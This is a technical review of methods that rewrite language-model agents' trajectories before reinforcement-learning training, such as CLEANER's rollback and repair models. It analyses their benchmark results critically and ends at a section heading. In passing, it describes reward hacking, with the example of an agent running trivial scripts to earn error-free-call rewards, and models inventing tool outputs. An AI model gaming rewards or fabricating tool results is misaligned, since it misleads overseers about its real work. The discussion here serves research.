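# Rewriting Agent Histories for Training: The Cost of Learning from Trajectories the Policy Would Not Produce

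## How agents learn from their own histories, and why the histories get edited

A language-model agent is a large language model running inside software, called the harness, that carries out the actions the model writes. The harness finds any command in the model's text, runs it and returns the result as further text for the model to continue from. Such agents can search the web, edit files and run programs. Developers train many of them by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task several times, a checker scores the results, and an optimiser makes the text of the better attempts more probable and the text of the worse ones less probable. The training data are therefore records of the model's own attempts, which contain many failures. Some recent methods edit these records before the model learns from them, replacing a failed step with its later correction. The edited record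 is cleaner, but the model would seldom have written it on its own.

### A coding agent and its history

Suppose an agent with access to a Python interpreter is asked to sum the digits of $2^{100}$. It reasons that it can turn the number into a string and sum the characters, so it writes `print(sum(str(2**100)))`. Python returns a traceback, the report it prints when a program crashes, because `sum` cannot add characters to a number. With the traceback in its context, the agent reasons that it must first convert each character to an integer, and writes `print(sum(int(d) for d in str(2**100)))`. This prints 115, which the agent gives as its answer, and 115 is correct.

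Xu, Chen and Li (2026), in *CLEANER*, a method for cleaning up records like this one, write the history before turn $t$ as

$$h_t = [x, (r_0, c_0, o_0), \ldots, (r_{t-1}, c_{t-1}, o_{t-1})]$$

Here $x$ is the question, $r$ a stretch of reasoning, $c$ the code and $o$ the observation, meaning whatever the interpreter sends back. A minus sign marks an observation that reports an error, a plus sign one that reports success. With $y$ for the final answer, the whole attempt is

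$$\tau = [x, (r_0, c_{\text{err}}, o^-), (r_1, c_{\text{corr}}, o^+), y]$$

This full record $\tau$ is called a trajectory, and letting the model attempt the task to produce it is called a rollout. The history $h_t$ is the part of the trajectory in the model's input when it chooses its next action.

The policy, written $\pi_\theta$, is the model seen as a rule that gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. The $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The probability of a longer passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it. The policy therefore has one probability of writing the corrected script straight after the question and another, presumably much higher, of writing it after a traceback that points to the mistake.

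Training is on-policy when the policy being updated generated the data in the same contexts that the update uses. Everything else is off-policy, including text written by human experts, output from another model or a much older version of the same model, and text altered after sampling.

### Copying a record and learning from a score

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simpler way to learn from a record. It adjusts $\theta$ to raise the log-probability of every token in a set of example responses:

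$$J_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the dataset, $y_t$ is token $t of the response, and $y_{<t}$ is everything in the response before it. Some of the tokens in an agent's trajectory came from the interpreter, and these are usually masked from the loss, so the model still sees them as context but isn't trained to predict them. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a handbook of practical lessons on post-training, treats this masking as mandatory. A model trained to predict tool output learns to make up what the tool would have returned, while the loss curve keeps falling smoothly.

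SFT trains a model to copy whatever the record holds, including mistakes. *Let It Flow* (2025), which describes the training of an agent model called ROME, raises this problem for long software-engineering trajectories and addresses it by extending the loss mask to turns whose tool calls failed.

Reinforcement learning uses a score where SFT uses an example to copy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) gives a formula that covers both. Each method multiplies the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta$, the direction in parameter space that makes a token more probable, by a coefficient and averages the result over some source of data. SFT uses a fixed dataset and a coefficient of 1, whereas reinforcement learning uses data from the current policy and a coefficient that depends on the reward.

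The source of the data matters even when the coefficient stays the same. *DeepSeekMath* compared fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-parameter model on correct answers sampled from the initial model with fine-tuning it on correct answers sampled from the current model as it trained. The two methods performed about equally early on, but sampling from the current model was clearly better later, when the policy had moved away from its starting point.

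Policy-gradient theory explains why reinforcement learning wants fresh samples. The quantity to maximise is the expected reward $J(\theta) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,R(x,y)$, a sum over all possible responses. Since the gradient of $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_\theta$ times the gradient of $\log \pi_\theta$, the gradient of the sum is again an expectation under the policy:

$$\nabla J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

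Nobody can enumerate all responses, so training estimates the expectation by averaging over a few samples. This estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average over many repetitions, if the samples are drawn from $\pi_\theta$. Suppose the policy chooses approach A in 20% of attempts, but 80% of the attempts in the data use A. Each term from A then counts four times as much as it should, and the average no longer estimates the gradient of $J$.

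Importance sampling, a standard correction, multiplies each sample by its probability under the policy being trained divided by its probability under the distribution that produced it. Han and Hu (2026) explain in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that for a whole response this ratio is a product over all tokens, so small discrepancies compound. A ratio of 1.01 at each of 1,000 tokens gives a product of roughly 21,000. A few samples then dominate the batch, and the variance of the weights can even be infinite for simple classes of policy (*Sample complexity of variance-reduced policy gradient*, 2026). Most systems therefore apply a separate ratio to each token. Han and Hu note that these ratios correct the choice of action at each history in the data but not how often each history appears, which still depends on the sampling policy. Clipping the ratios, which is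 also common, reduces variance but adds some bias.

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025) question whether on-policy data are the foundation. In *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm*, they derive a widely used form of the update without assuming anything about where the samples came from. They start from the goal of improving on the current policy without moving far from it, and show that one gradient step towards that goal gives the same formula. On this view, dropping bad samples or giving good ones more weight is a legitimate way to steer the policy, although it breaks the assumptions of policy-gradient theory. However, they note that the derivation does not guarantee convergence to the best policy on arbitrary data, and they give a case with three actions in which the plain update can settle on a worse one. Off-policy records can therefore still be useful for training,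 but the update is no longer guaranteed to point towards higher reward, and something else has to replace that guarantee.

### Comparing attempts within a group

The algorithm behind most of the work on editing trajectories is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. For each question it samples a group of $G$ attempts and scores each with an outcome reward, a single number $R_i$ for the final result of attempt $i$. The advantage of an attempt says how much better it did than its group:

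$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\ldots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\ldots,R_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. Every token the model wrote in attempt $i$ receives the same $A_i$. The policy then maximises a clipped objective, given here in the form used by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*:

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\mathcal{J}_1 + \cdots + \mathcal{J}_G}{G}\right], \qquad \mathcal{J}_i = \frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{t=1}^{L_i}\min\Big(w_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(w_{i,t},1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\Big)$$

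$$w_{i,t} = \frac{p_{i,t}}{p^{\text{old}}_{i,t}}$$

The expectation is over questions and groups of attempts. $\mathcal{J}_i$ is the contribution of attempt $i$, $L_i$ is the number of tokens in it, and $p_{i,t}$ is the probability that $\pi_\theta$ gives to its $t$-th token, given the question and the tokens before it. For an agent, the sum over $t$ skips the interpreter's tokens. $p^{\text{old}}_{i,t}$ is the same token's probability under $\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}$, the policy that produced the attempts, so $w_{i,t}$ is the importance ratio of one token. It equals 1 at the first gradient step and drifts as $\theta$ changes. The clip function keeps the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ often near 0.2. The clipped objective stops raising the probability of a token with positive advantage once its ratio exceeds $1+\epsilon$, and stops lowering the probability of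 a token with negative advantage once its ratio falls below $1-\epsilon$. Many versions also subtract a penalty for drifting from a fixed reference model. Yang and colleagues still class GRPO as on-policy because its ratio only has to correct for the small drift within one round of updates.

Suppose the coding agent makes four attempts at the digit question. Attempt 1 writes the correct script on the first try and answers 115. Attempt 2 is the trajectory described above, with the traceback and the correction. Attempt 3 writes `2*100` instead of `2**100`, so the script runs without an error but gives the wrong answer, 2. Attempt 4 hits the same traceback as attempt 2 and fixes the script the same way, but after the script prints 115, the agent miscopies it as 151. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1.

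If only attempt 2 had succeeded, the mean would have been 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, giving attempt 2 an advantage of about +1.73 and the others −0.58 each. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages on questions that nearly all attempts get right or nearly all get wrong. If all four attempts score the same, their deviations from the mean are zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

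### The failed script shares the credit

In attempt 2 the crashed script and its correction both receive +1, so the update makes each more probable in its own context. In attempt 4 the same two scripts both receive −1, although the second was right and the error came later. *TRACE* (2026), a method for scoring single turns, points out that an outcome reward can rank a successful trajectory above a failed one but cannot separate the useful tool calls within a trajectory from the redundant or harmful ones.

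Xu and colleagues treat the credit given to failed calls as a main obstacle in training small agents. They also say that errors and long tracebacks fill the context and may disrupt later reasoning. In their training curves, bursts of failed calls coincide with drops in accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, but the timing doesn't show which causes the other.

*rStar2-Agent* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft report on a mathematics agent, provides the more direct measurement. It tracks the share of tool calls that failed within correctly answered trajectories. Under ordinary GRPO, this share fell at first and then levelled off at around 15% for Qwen2.5-32B and 10% for Qwen3-14B.

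Outcome rewards do not necessarily teach agents to make mistakes. Over many groups, the average change in a failed script's probability depends on how often attempts succeed after it, compared with how often they succeed overall. If the agent answers correctly 80% of the time overall but only 60% of the time after a traceback, the failed script becomes less likely on average, even if a single lucky trajectory reinforces it. This decrease disappears when the agent recovers so reliably that errors no longer reduce its chance of answering correctly. One would then expect a plateau, which fits the curves of Shang and colleagues, who read them as training that treats errors as acceptable. With only a handful of attempts per question, individual updates also vary widely around the average.

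The same crude credit can also penalize good actions. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model whose accuracy rose early in training and then fell below that of a comparison model without tools, while a shrinking share of its tool calls ran successfully. Incorrect trajectories in these runs contained more tool-call text per turn than correct ones, partly because the model tends to retry after an error. As a result, the training signal on tool calls, summed over a batch, was mostly negative, and it discouraged good calls and successful recoveries along with bad ones. The objective also gave long trajectories more weight, which alone turned the total from positive to negative in 73.6% of batches.

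### What to do with a flawed record

One option is to leave the history unedited. A deployed agent will encounter tracebacks, and a trajectory that includes an error and its correction shows how to handle them. In *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) go further and create extra training from failures. They keep the failed call in the history, add an error message, and have the current policy make several new attempts from that point. They do this because small models recover poorly from errors. On a benchmark of multi-turn tool use, Qwen3-8B recovered from only about 20% of its execution errors.

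Filtering leaves the text of trajectories intact and changes which ones the update uses. Shang and colleagues sample 32 attempts per question and train on 16, favoring correct ones with few tool errors and clean formatting and choosing incorrect ones at random. Tool errors in the correct trajectories then kept falling, whereas under ordinary GRPO they had stopped improving. *PyVision-RL* (2026), which trains agents that work with images, also samples more attempts than it trains on and discards those in which the interaction with the environment broke down. The policy produced every trajectory that survives such a filter, although the mix has changed. Filtering requires more computation, because sampling 32 attempts to train on 16 doubles the rollouts, which Xu and colleagues put at more than 80% of training time.

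A developer can also reward clean execution directly, with a score for each turn or a penalty for each failed call. Shang and colleagues decided against this. Such rewards need careful tuning, can discourage exploration early in training, and invite reward hacking, where the model earns the reward without doing what it was meant to encourage. For example, an agent rewarded for error-free calls could run trivial scripts repeatedly. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* uses a milder method, adjusting the advantages on tool-call tokens so that their average within a group never falls below zero.

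The remaining option is to rewrite the trajectory. CLEANER puts the successful correction where the failed call used to be and trains on the result. *TrajEvolve* (2026) also alters trajectories, on the argument that exact credit for every step of a long task is too hard to estimate. Rewriting promises the clean data of a filter without the doubled sampling, and it needs no extra reward for the model to exploit. For the digit question the edited record would be

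$$\tau' = [x, (r_0, c_{\text{corr}}, o^+), y]$$

In the edited history $\tau'$, the script runs, prints 115, and gives the right answer. But the agent wrote $c_{\text{corr}}$ after seeing a traceback, which $\tau'$ leaves out. Suppose the policy writes that script directly after the question in one attempt out of twenty, and after the traceback in nine out of ten. The update then trains on a history the agent seldom reaches by itself, and the history it usually reaches, which ends in an error message, is no longer in the data. What is lost by training on histories the policy would rarely produce?

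## Replacing a failed step with its later correction

CLEANER edits the agent's history while the attempt is still in progress. When a script crashes, the training software holds back the failed turn and shows the agent the error in a temporary copy of the history. It waits for the agent to write a script that runs, then puts that script in the real history where the crashed one would have gone. The agent then carries on as if its code had worked the first time. Xu and colleagues call this procedure Similarity-Aware Adaptive Rollback.

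### How the rollback works

Suppose the agent has reached the history $h_t$ and writes reasoning $r_t$ and code $c_t$, and the interpreter returns an error $o_t^-$. The software leaves $h_t$ as it is and builds a temporary history

$$\tilde{h}_t = h_t \oplus (r_t, c_t, o_t^-)$$

where $\oplus$ means appending. From $\tilde{h}_t$ the policy writes new reasoning $r'_{\text{aux}}$ and new code $c'_t$, which the interpreter runs. If the new code crashes as well, the agent tries again, up to a limit $K$ that Xu and colleagues set to 3. They found that lower limits recovered noticeably fewer trajectories and that higher ones added little. They do not say what happens after a third failure. There is then no working script to put in, so presumably the errors stay in the history.

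Once a correction runs, the software places before it either the old reasoning $r_t$, which led to code that crashed, or $r'_{\text{aux}}$, which responds to an error that the edited history will not contain. The choice depends on the string similarity between the failed and corrected scripts. A small change suggests a slip such as a typo, so the old reasoning was probably sound. A large change suggests that the agent gave up its approach, so the old reasoning would no longer fit the code.

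Xu and colleagues measure similarity with `SequenceMatcher`, a tool in Python's standard library. As the Python documentation's *difflib* page explains, it finds the longest block that two sequences share, repeats the search in the pieces to the left and right of that block, and returns

$$\text{ratio} = \frac{2M}{T}$$

where $M$ is the number of matching elements and $T$ is the total number of elements in both sequences. Identical scripts score 1 and scripts with nothing in common score 0. If the score is at least 0.5, the software attaches the new code to the old reasoning and records the turn as $(r_t, c'_t, o'_t)$, where $o'_t$ is the output of the new code. If the score is lower, it replaces the reasoning too and records $(r'_{\text{aux}}, c'_t, o'_t)$.

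### The digit question in both branches

In the digit example, the crashed script `print(sum(str(2**100)))` has 23 characters and its correction, `print(sum(int(d) for d in str(2**100)))`, has 39. All 23 characters of the crashed script reappear in the correction, in the blocks `print(sum(` and `str(2**100)))`. The score is therefore $2 \times 23 / 62$, or about 0.74, and the old reasoning stays. In the edited history, the agent reasons that it can turn the number into a string and sum the characters, then writes the corrected script and gets 115. That reasoning doesn't mention converting the characters to integers, because the agent only thought of this after the traceback. The update trains the policy to write the conversion without first reasoning about it, which seems harmless in such a small case.

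Now suppose the agent had reacted to the traceback by giving up on strings and extracting the digits by arithmetic:

```python
n, s = 2**100, 0
while n:
    s += n % 10
    n //= 10
print(s)
```

This also prints 115, but `SequenceMatcher` matches only 8 characters and the score is about 0.19. The software discards the old reasoning and puts the reasoning from after the crash in front of the loop. That reasoning may well begin with a remark that `sum` cannot add characters, even though the edited history no longer contains an attempt to add any. Xu and colleagues do not describe a step that removes such remarks.

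The score compares characters, so it is only a rough guide to whether the agent changed its approach. A correction more than three times as long as the failed script always scores below 0.5, even if it contains the whole failed script. A one-character change to a long script scores close to 1, even if it changes the method. By default, according to the Python documentation, the tool treats an element as junk if its repeats make up more than 1% of a sequence of 200 or more elements. If CLEANER compares scripts character by character, that rule covers most of the common letters, spaces and brackets in a script of ordinary length, and it can lower the score of two long, nearly identical scripts. Xu and colleagues do not say whether they turn it off. They describe the method as robust to the choice of threshold and recommend values between 0.5 and 1, but they give no scores for any other value.

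The rollback also responds only to crashes. It would not change attempt 3, in which the agent wrote `2*100` and got a wrong answer without an error message. It accepts any correction that runs, even a script that merely suppresses the exception. Because the edit comes before the reward, it also applies to failed attempts. In attempt 4, the agent fixed its script and then miscopied 115 as 151. If the agent made the same mistake after a rollback, the update would make the correct script less probable directly after the question, even though the script didn't cause the failure.

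### Editing during the attempt or afterwards

After a rollback, the next history $h_{t+1}$ contains the corrected turn and no trace of the crash. The policy writes all later turns from that history, so they come from the same contexts that the update uses. But the agent wrote the corrected script with the error in its context, so Xu and colleagues recompute the script's log-probability under the edited history before the update.

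Editing a finished trajectory is harder, because the agent wrote the later turns with the failure in its context. Suppose the agent had ended attempt 2 by reasoning that "unlike the last script, this one ran, so the answer is 115". If an editor deletes the crashed turn, this sentence refers to a script that is no longer in the record, and a model trained on the record learns to mention failures that never happened.

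Methods that prune finished trajectories therefore need a way to find and repair such references. *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a language model for this, with instructions that the round after a deletion must not open with phrases such as "that didn't work". The model may rewrite the first sentence or two of that round but must preserve the round's conclusion and tool call. *WebClipper* (2026), which prunes web agents' trajectories, rewrites reasoning only where a deletion has made two separate turns adjacent. The rewriting model is given the deleted steps, so it can remove mentions of them while keeping the argument connected.

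Better wording does not help if a later action depended on what the agent learned in the deleted step. If an agent found a name in one search and used it in the next, deleting the first search makes the second look like a lucky guess. *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement* instructs the model not to delete a round whose output appears in the final answer or a later tool call, and to keep a round when in doubt. *EvoIn* (2026) adds a check against the environment by replaying each rewritten trajectory in full, so that the observations match the edited actions. It allows a step to be deleted only if nothing later provably relies on it.

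*SynthAgent* (2025), which produces training data for web agents, skips the replay. It deletes redundant steps and sometimes swaps two steps whose order should not matter, such as opening a filter and setting a sort order. It waits until the end to edit, on the grounds that an editor who can see the whole trajectory and the final task can tell a useful detour from a dead end. CLEANER edits earlier, when the available information shows that one script crashed and another ran, but not whether either will matter.

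*CUA-Master* (2026), a system for training agents that operate a computer, waits until an attempt has ended in failure but still has the agent write the later turns itself. It estimates the earliest step at which the attempt went wrong, restores a snapshot of the machine from before that step, and lets the agent continue from there with feedback on the failure as a hint. It then keeps the most efficient successful branch. The new steps don't refer to the discarded ones, because the agent never saw those when it wrote the new steps, although the hint did influence what it wrote. This requires a second run through part of the task, whereas CLEANER uses corrections that the agent would mostly have written anyway.

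Some evidence suggests that trajectories assembled after the fact make poor training data. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (Yu, Yang et al., 2025) compares models fine-tuned on two datasets. In the stitched dataset, an editor had replaced passages of written reasoning with tool calls and their results. The other dataset contained real tool use from beginning to end. Qwen3-4B averaged 3.65% on AIME 2025 after training on the stitched data and 29.79% after training on the real data, while Qwen2.5-7B averaged 5.21% and 18.24%, respectively. The datasets also differed in their problems and in how the trajectories were produced, so stitching may not account for the whole gap. Replacing reasoning with tool calls is also a more drastic edit than swapping one script for another.

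Yu and colleagues attribute the advantage of the real data partly to its examples of agents recovering from failed attempts. CLEANER removes such examples during reinforcement learning, but its models start from supervised fine-tuning on Yu and colleagues' data, so they have already been trained on recoveries before the rollbacks begin.

### Scores with and without the rollback

Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a mixture of mathematics, programming and science questions. They used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, with 16 attempts per question and an outcome reward of 1 or −1. Their baseline used the same settings without the rollback. They tested the models on the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams, GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and LiveCodeBench (programming problems).

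The baseline and CLEANER each trained for 250 steps. Xu and colleagues also compare their 4-billion-parameter model with DemyAgent-4B, which Yu and colleagues trained from the same Qwen3 model without rewriting, and which they list at 750 steps. The scores are percentages of correct answers on a single attempt:

| 4B model | Steps | AIME24 | AIME25 | GPQA | LiveCodeBench-v6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
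| DAPO baseline | 250 | 66.7 | 59.4 | 56.9 | 26.6 |
| CLEANER, rollback off during the test | 250 | 72.1 | 64.6 | 59.8 | 26.6 |
| CLEANER, rollback on during the test | 250 | 72.7 | 67.1 | 60.2 | 26.8 |
| DemyAgent-4B | 750 | 72.6 | 70.0 | 58.5 | 26.8 |

Xu and colleagues' headline results come from tests with the rollback on, where the software still hides crashes from the trained agent but not from the baseline. Turning the rollback off makes the comparison fairer, and reduces the gain on AIME25 from 7.7 points to 5.2. The gains on AIME24 and GPQA stay closer to their headline values, at 5.4 and 2.9 points. Xu and colleagues take the small drop as evidence that the policy has learned the lesson and no longer needs the software. They also suggest leaving the rollback on in use, which lengthened the evaluation from 106 minutes to 115. They do not report the baseline with the rollback on,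 which would show how much hiding errors helps a model that never trained with the rollback.

The learning rate matters at least as much for AIME25. The scores in the table come from a rate of $2\times10^{-6}$. At $1\times10^{-6}$, the baseline scored 63.3 on AIME25 and CLEANER, presumably with the rollback, scored 64.2, a gain of 0.9 points. Much of CLEANER's advantage at the higher rate therefore comes from the baseline doing badly there. If each method gets its better learning rate and the rollback is off, CLEANER leads by 1.3 points on AIME25 and 5.2 on AIME24. A year's AIME has only 30 problems, so even with 16 attempts at each, random sampling alone would give each score a standard error of roughly one to two points. Xu and colleagues don't report how much the scores vary across repeated training runs. The AIME24 gain looks real enough to take seriously, but the AIME25 gain could be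 noise.

On the newer LiveCodeBench problems, v6, CLEANER barely differs from the baseline. This is somewhat surprising, since a method that replaces broken code with working code might be expected to help most with programming. The 5% gain that Xu and colleagues report is on the full benchmark, where the score rose from 49.5 to 54.9, and they don't give a full-benchmark score with the rollback off. Yu and colleagues also list the original Qwen3-4B at 35.1 on v6 without any tools, well above all the trained agents. That score may come from different test settings, but it provides no evidence that training improved the agents on these problems.

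For Qwen2.5-7B, CLEANER raised AIME24 from 40.2 to 44.6, AIME25 from 27.3 to 31.0 and GPQA from 35.9 to 40.0. LiveCodeBench-v6 was almost unchanged at 13.1. This model trained on 70% edited and 30% unedited trajectories. Xu and colleagues do not report its scores without the rollback.

They also report an 8% gain in pass@16, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 16 attempts, and interpret it as better exploration. Their results for the 4B model do not support this. Its pass@16 rose from 84.4 to 87.6 on AIME24 but fell from 84.2 to 84.1 on AIME25. On AIME25, at least, the model became more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve. The 7B model's pass@16 rose by 5.2 points on AIME24 and 8.4 points on AIME25.

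### A third of the training steps?

Xu and colleagues say that CLEANER matches DemyAgent-4B with a third of the training. It matches it on AIME24 and scores higher on GPQA, but on AIME25 it scores 2.9 points lower with the rollback on and 5.4 points lower with it off.

The 750-step count also makes training without rewriting look slower than it is. Yu and colleagues report that their own recipe, with no rewriting, reached 70.93% on AIME24 and 68.13% on AIME25 within 450 steps. At 64 questions per batch, those steps used 28,800 questions, compared with 32,000 for CLEANER's 250 steps at 128 per batch. The number of attempts per question may have differed, and Yu and colleagues used a different reward, with a small bonus for tool calls and a penalty for overlong answers. Still, training on unedited trajectories reached similar scores with a similar number of questions. The DAPO baseline of Xu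 and colleagues scored only 59.4 on AIME25 at about the same point, so it may understate what training without rewriting can do.

Another missing comparison is with filtering. Xu and colleagues reject the filter of Shang and colleagues as too resource-intensive, but they do not run it on their own models. *Tool-Aware Optimization with Entropy Guidance for Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports steadier training and higher accuracy on Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B with a method that filters out trajectories whose tool calls failed. The method has other components, so the filter may not account for all of the improvement. Still, the result suggests that part of CLEANER's gain may come from keeping failed calls out of the batch, which a filter also does, and that replacing them with corrections may add less than it seems.

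### Starting from a struggling baseline

Xu and colleagues also turned the rollback on partway through training. They took the baseline at step 200, when it averaged 0.6 failed tool calls per trajectory, and continued training it with CLEANER. Failed calls soon fell to a low level, and the agent made fewer tool calls overall. Accuracy rose by 5.2 points on AIME24 and 1.0 on AIME25, but the model did not catch up with one trained with the rollback from the start.

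The fall in failed calls is weaker evidence than it appears. The rollback removes failed calls from trajectories, so a count taken from edited trajectories drops immediately, even if the agent's first scripts crash as often as before. The share of first scripts that crash would be more informative. The rise in accuracy is stronger evidence, but some of it may come from the additional training, since Xu and colleagues compare results only before and after the switch and give no scores for a baseline that continued training without it.

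### The discarded errors as negative examples

CLEANER discards the crashed script, so the update neither rewards nor penalises it. The script loses probability only because the correction gains some. Xu and colleagues thought this wasted useful information, so they tried training on the discarded scripts as examples of what to avoid.

They paired each failed tool call with its correction and applied Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that raises the probability of a preferred response relative to a rejected one. They masked out everything except the tool call and added the resulting gradient to the GRPO gradient at every step. The model became slightly better at repairing individual pieces of code, but its success rate on complex tasks did not improve, and training collapsed later in the run.

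Xu and colleagues explain that a failed tool call often begins with faulty reasoning. Early in training, many corrections fix typing errors, but later ones increasingly change the approach. In the digit example, the penalty would make `print(sum(str(2**100)))` less probable without changing the reasoning behind it, which is that one can turn the number into a string and sum the characters. The agent would still reason this way but then have to write something else. They suspect that this disconnect discourages complex code without improving the reasoning. They add that models write more sophisticated code as their reasoning improves, and that putting extra weight on a few tokens in a trajectory can destabilise training.

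This explanation fits the timing of the collapse, but Xu and colleagues give no scores for these runs and did not test it, for instance by including the reasoning in the pairs. An imbalance in the pairs could also have contributed. The agent wrote the rejected script before seeing a traceback and the preferred one after, so the comparison partly rewards knowledge that the agent does not have when it writes its first script.

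## Rewriting by a repair model, by hindsight, or by a second run

In CLEANER, the policy itself writes the replacement for a failed step, and the interpreter runs it before it enters the history. Some other methods use a different model to write the new text, so the training data may include text the policy would hardly ever write. Some methods don't run the edited trajectory, which may then describe results the environment would never return.

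### New reasoning around the same actions

The smallest of these edits changes only the agent's reasoning. In *SynPlanResearch-R1*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) train agents that answer questions by searching the web and reading pages. With reinforcement learning alone, such agents tended to answer after too few searches and seldom opened a page, so Zeng and colleagues first fine-tune the model on example trajectories that explore more.

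To produce the examples, Zeng and colleagues draw a random plan of three to eight tool calls. The first call is always a search, and each later one is equally likely to be a search or a page visit. They put the plan in the prompt of a larger model, Qwen3-32B. Because the model often departs from the plan, they also start each of its thoughts with a ready-made cue, such as a remark that one of the links may be worth inspecting. With an ordinary prompt, the model averaged 1.4 tool calls per question. Adding the plan raised this to 2.05, but the model followed the plan in only 28% of trajectories. With the cues as well, it averaged 4.36 calls and followed the plan in 77%. Zeng and colleagues sample 16 trajectories per question and keep those with a correct answer and a valid format.

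The cues are long and repetitive, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet then rewrites every thought. Its prompt contains the question, the earlier steps with their rewritten thoughts, and the next action, but not the original thought. Claude writes a short thought that justifies this action, although the actual reason for it was often a coin toss in the random plan. The actions and observations stay the same, so nothing has to be rerun.

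After reinforcement learning, the 8-billion-parameter model averaged an F1 score (the overlap between the given answer and the correct one) of 0.580 on seven benchmarks, compared with 0.547 for the best competing method. The rewriting contributed little. Removing it lowered scores on four groups of benchmarks by 0.002 to 0.013, while removing the cues lowered three of the four by 0.038 to 0.063 and raised the score on GPQA. The agent's choice of actions apparently mattered much more than the reasoning around them. However, reinforcement learning could already have trained unsuitable wording out of the policy, so the rewriting might matter more in a model trained only on the examples.

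### A larger model repairs the whole trajectory

Gong, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Guided by Trajectories*, let a repair model replace everything. They begin with 10,000 questions and two attempts at each, from a model that can search Wikipedia and run Python. Attempts with a wrong answer go straight to repair. The others get a quality score

$$S = 0.4\,S_{\text{conf}} + 0.3\,S_{\text{len}} + 0.3\,S_{\text{rep}}$$

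where $S_{\text{len}}$ favours short attempts and $S_{\text{rep}}$ penalises repeated phrases. $S_{\text{conf}}$ is 1 unless the attempt contains a word such as "maybe", "perhaps" or "recheck", in which case it is 0. To count as high quality, an attempt must score above 0.86. A single "maybe" limits the score to 0.6, so no attempt in which the agent voices doubt in these words can pass.

Of the 20,000 attempts, 5,938 passed. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct rewrites the other 14,062. Its prompt contains the question, the failed attempt, and whether the answer was right or wrong, but not the correct answer. The prompt instructs the model to work out silently what went wrong and then write a new trajectory from scratch, without uncertain words. The new trajectory must pass the same test, and it did for 60% of the attempts that had a correct answer but a low score and 49% of those with a wrong answer. The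 7,178 successful repairs make up more than half of the 13,116 trajectories in the fine-tuning set.

Gong and colleagues do not say clearly whether the environment runs the repaired tool calls. The prompt tells the model which tags to put around search results and program output. If the model writes the whole trajectory in one pass, it would have to invent those results and that output. The check on the final answer would catch some inventions, but a made-up search result that leads to the right answer would pass.

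In one of their examples, the agent originally runs faulty code, suspects a mistake, rewrites the code and gets the right answer. The repaired version removes the mistake and its correction, so the code is right the first time. The scoring rule favours this outcome throughout the dataset because it rejects any trajectory in which the agent says it will recheck its work.

The repairs did little for accuracy, even though they more than doubled the amount of data. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the full set averaged 28.84 on four benchmarks, and one fine-tuned without the repairs averaged 28.77. With the repairs, three scores were higher by 0.3 to 1.8 points, and the AIME24 score was lower by one problem out of 30. Gong and colleagues call the drop without repairs significant, but the average fell by only 0.07 points. They also do not test whether the 32-billion-parameter model needs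 to see the failed attempt. It might have produced equally good examples by answering the questions from scratch.

Gong and colleagues also pair each repair with its original and train a reward model to prefer the repair. Adding this reward to reinforcement learning raised the average score from 28.97 to 34.95. Five of those six points come from AIME24, where the model solved seven problems instead of one.

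### Turning a failure into a success at another goal

A failed attempt at one task may still show how to do another. Hindsight experience replay (Andrychowicz et al., 2017) uses this to train policies that take a goal as input. If the agent aims for state $s$ but ends up in $s'$, the method stores the attempt as a successful example of reaching $s'$. It changes only the goal and keeps the real actions and observations.

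In *Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting* (Hu, Van Durme and colleagues, 2025), a language model changes the steps as well. After each attempt, the model summarises what happened, lists other goals it could now achieve, and writes a short plan for each. In one example, the agent fails to pick up a grey key but sees a grey star along the way. The model writes a three-step plan for fetching the star, though the agent never fetched it. The plan goes into a memory that the agent can read in later attempts. If the memory already holds a plan for the same goal, only the shorter one stays.

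The method stores plans in memory without running them first. To check the plans' quality, Hu and colleagues gave the agent 40 to follow, and it reached the goal with 34. In four of the failures the agent departed from the plan, and in the other two the plan contained an impossible step. This is a good rate, but the environment was simple, with four objects spread over four rooms. In that environment, the method raised the average reward by 80% over an agent that did not learn from earlier attempts. In a second environment, where the agent collects information from simulated colleagues, the method also beat that agent but was less accurate than a method that stores only general reflections.

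Hu and colleagues use the plans only in the prompt and never update the model's weights, so the agent can still read the plan when it acts. A policy trained to carry out such plans from memory would face a harder problem, because it would have to head for the star without a plan in its prompt, and possibly without ever having seen the star.

### Deleting steps and replaying the rest

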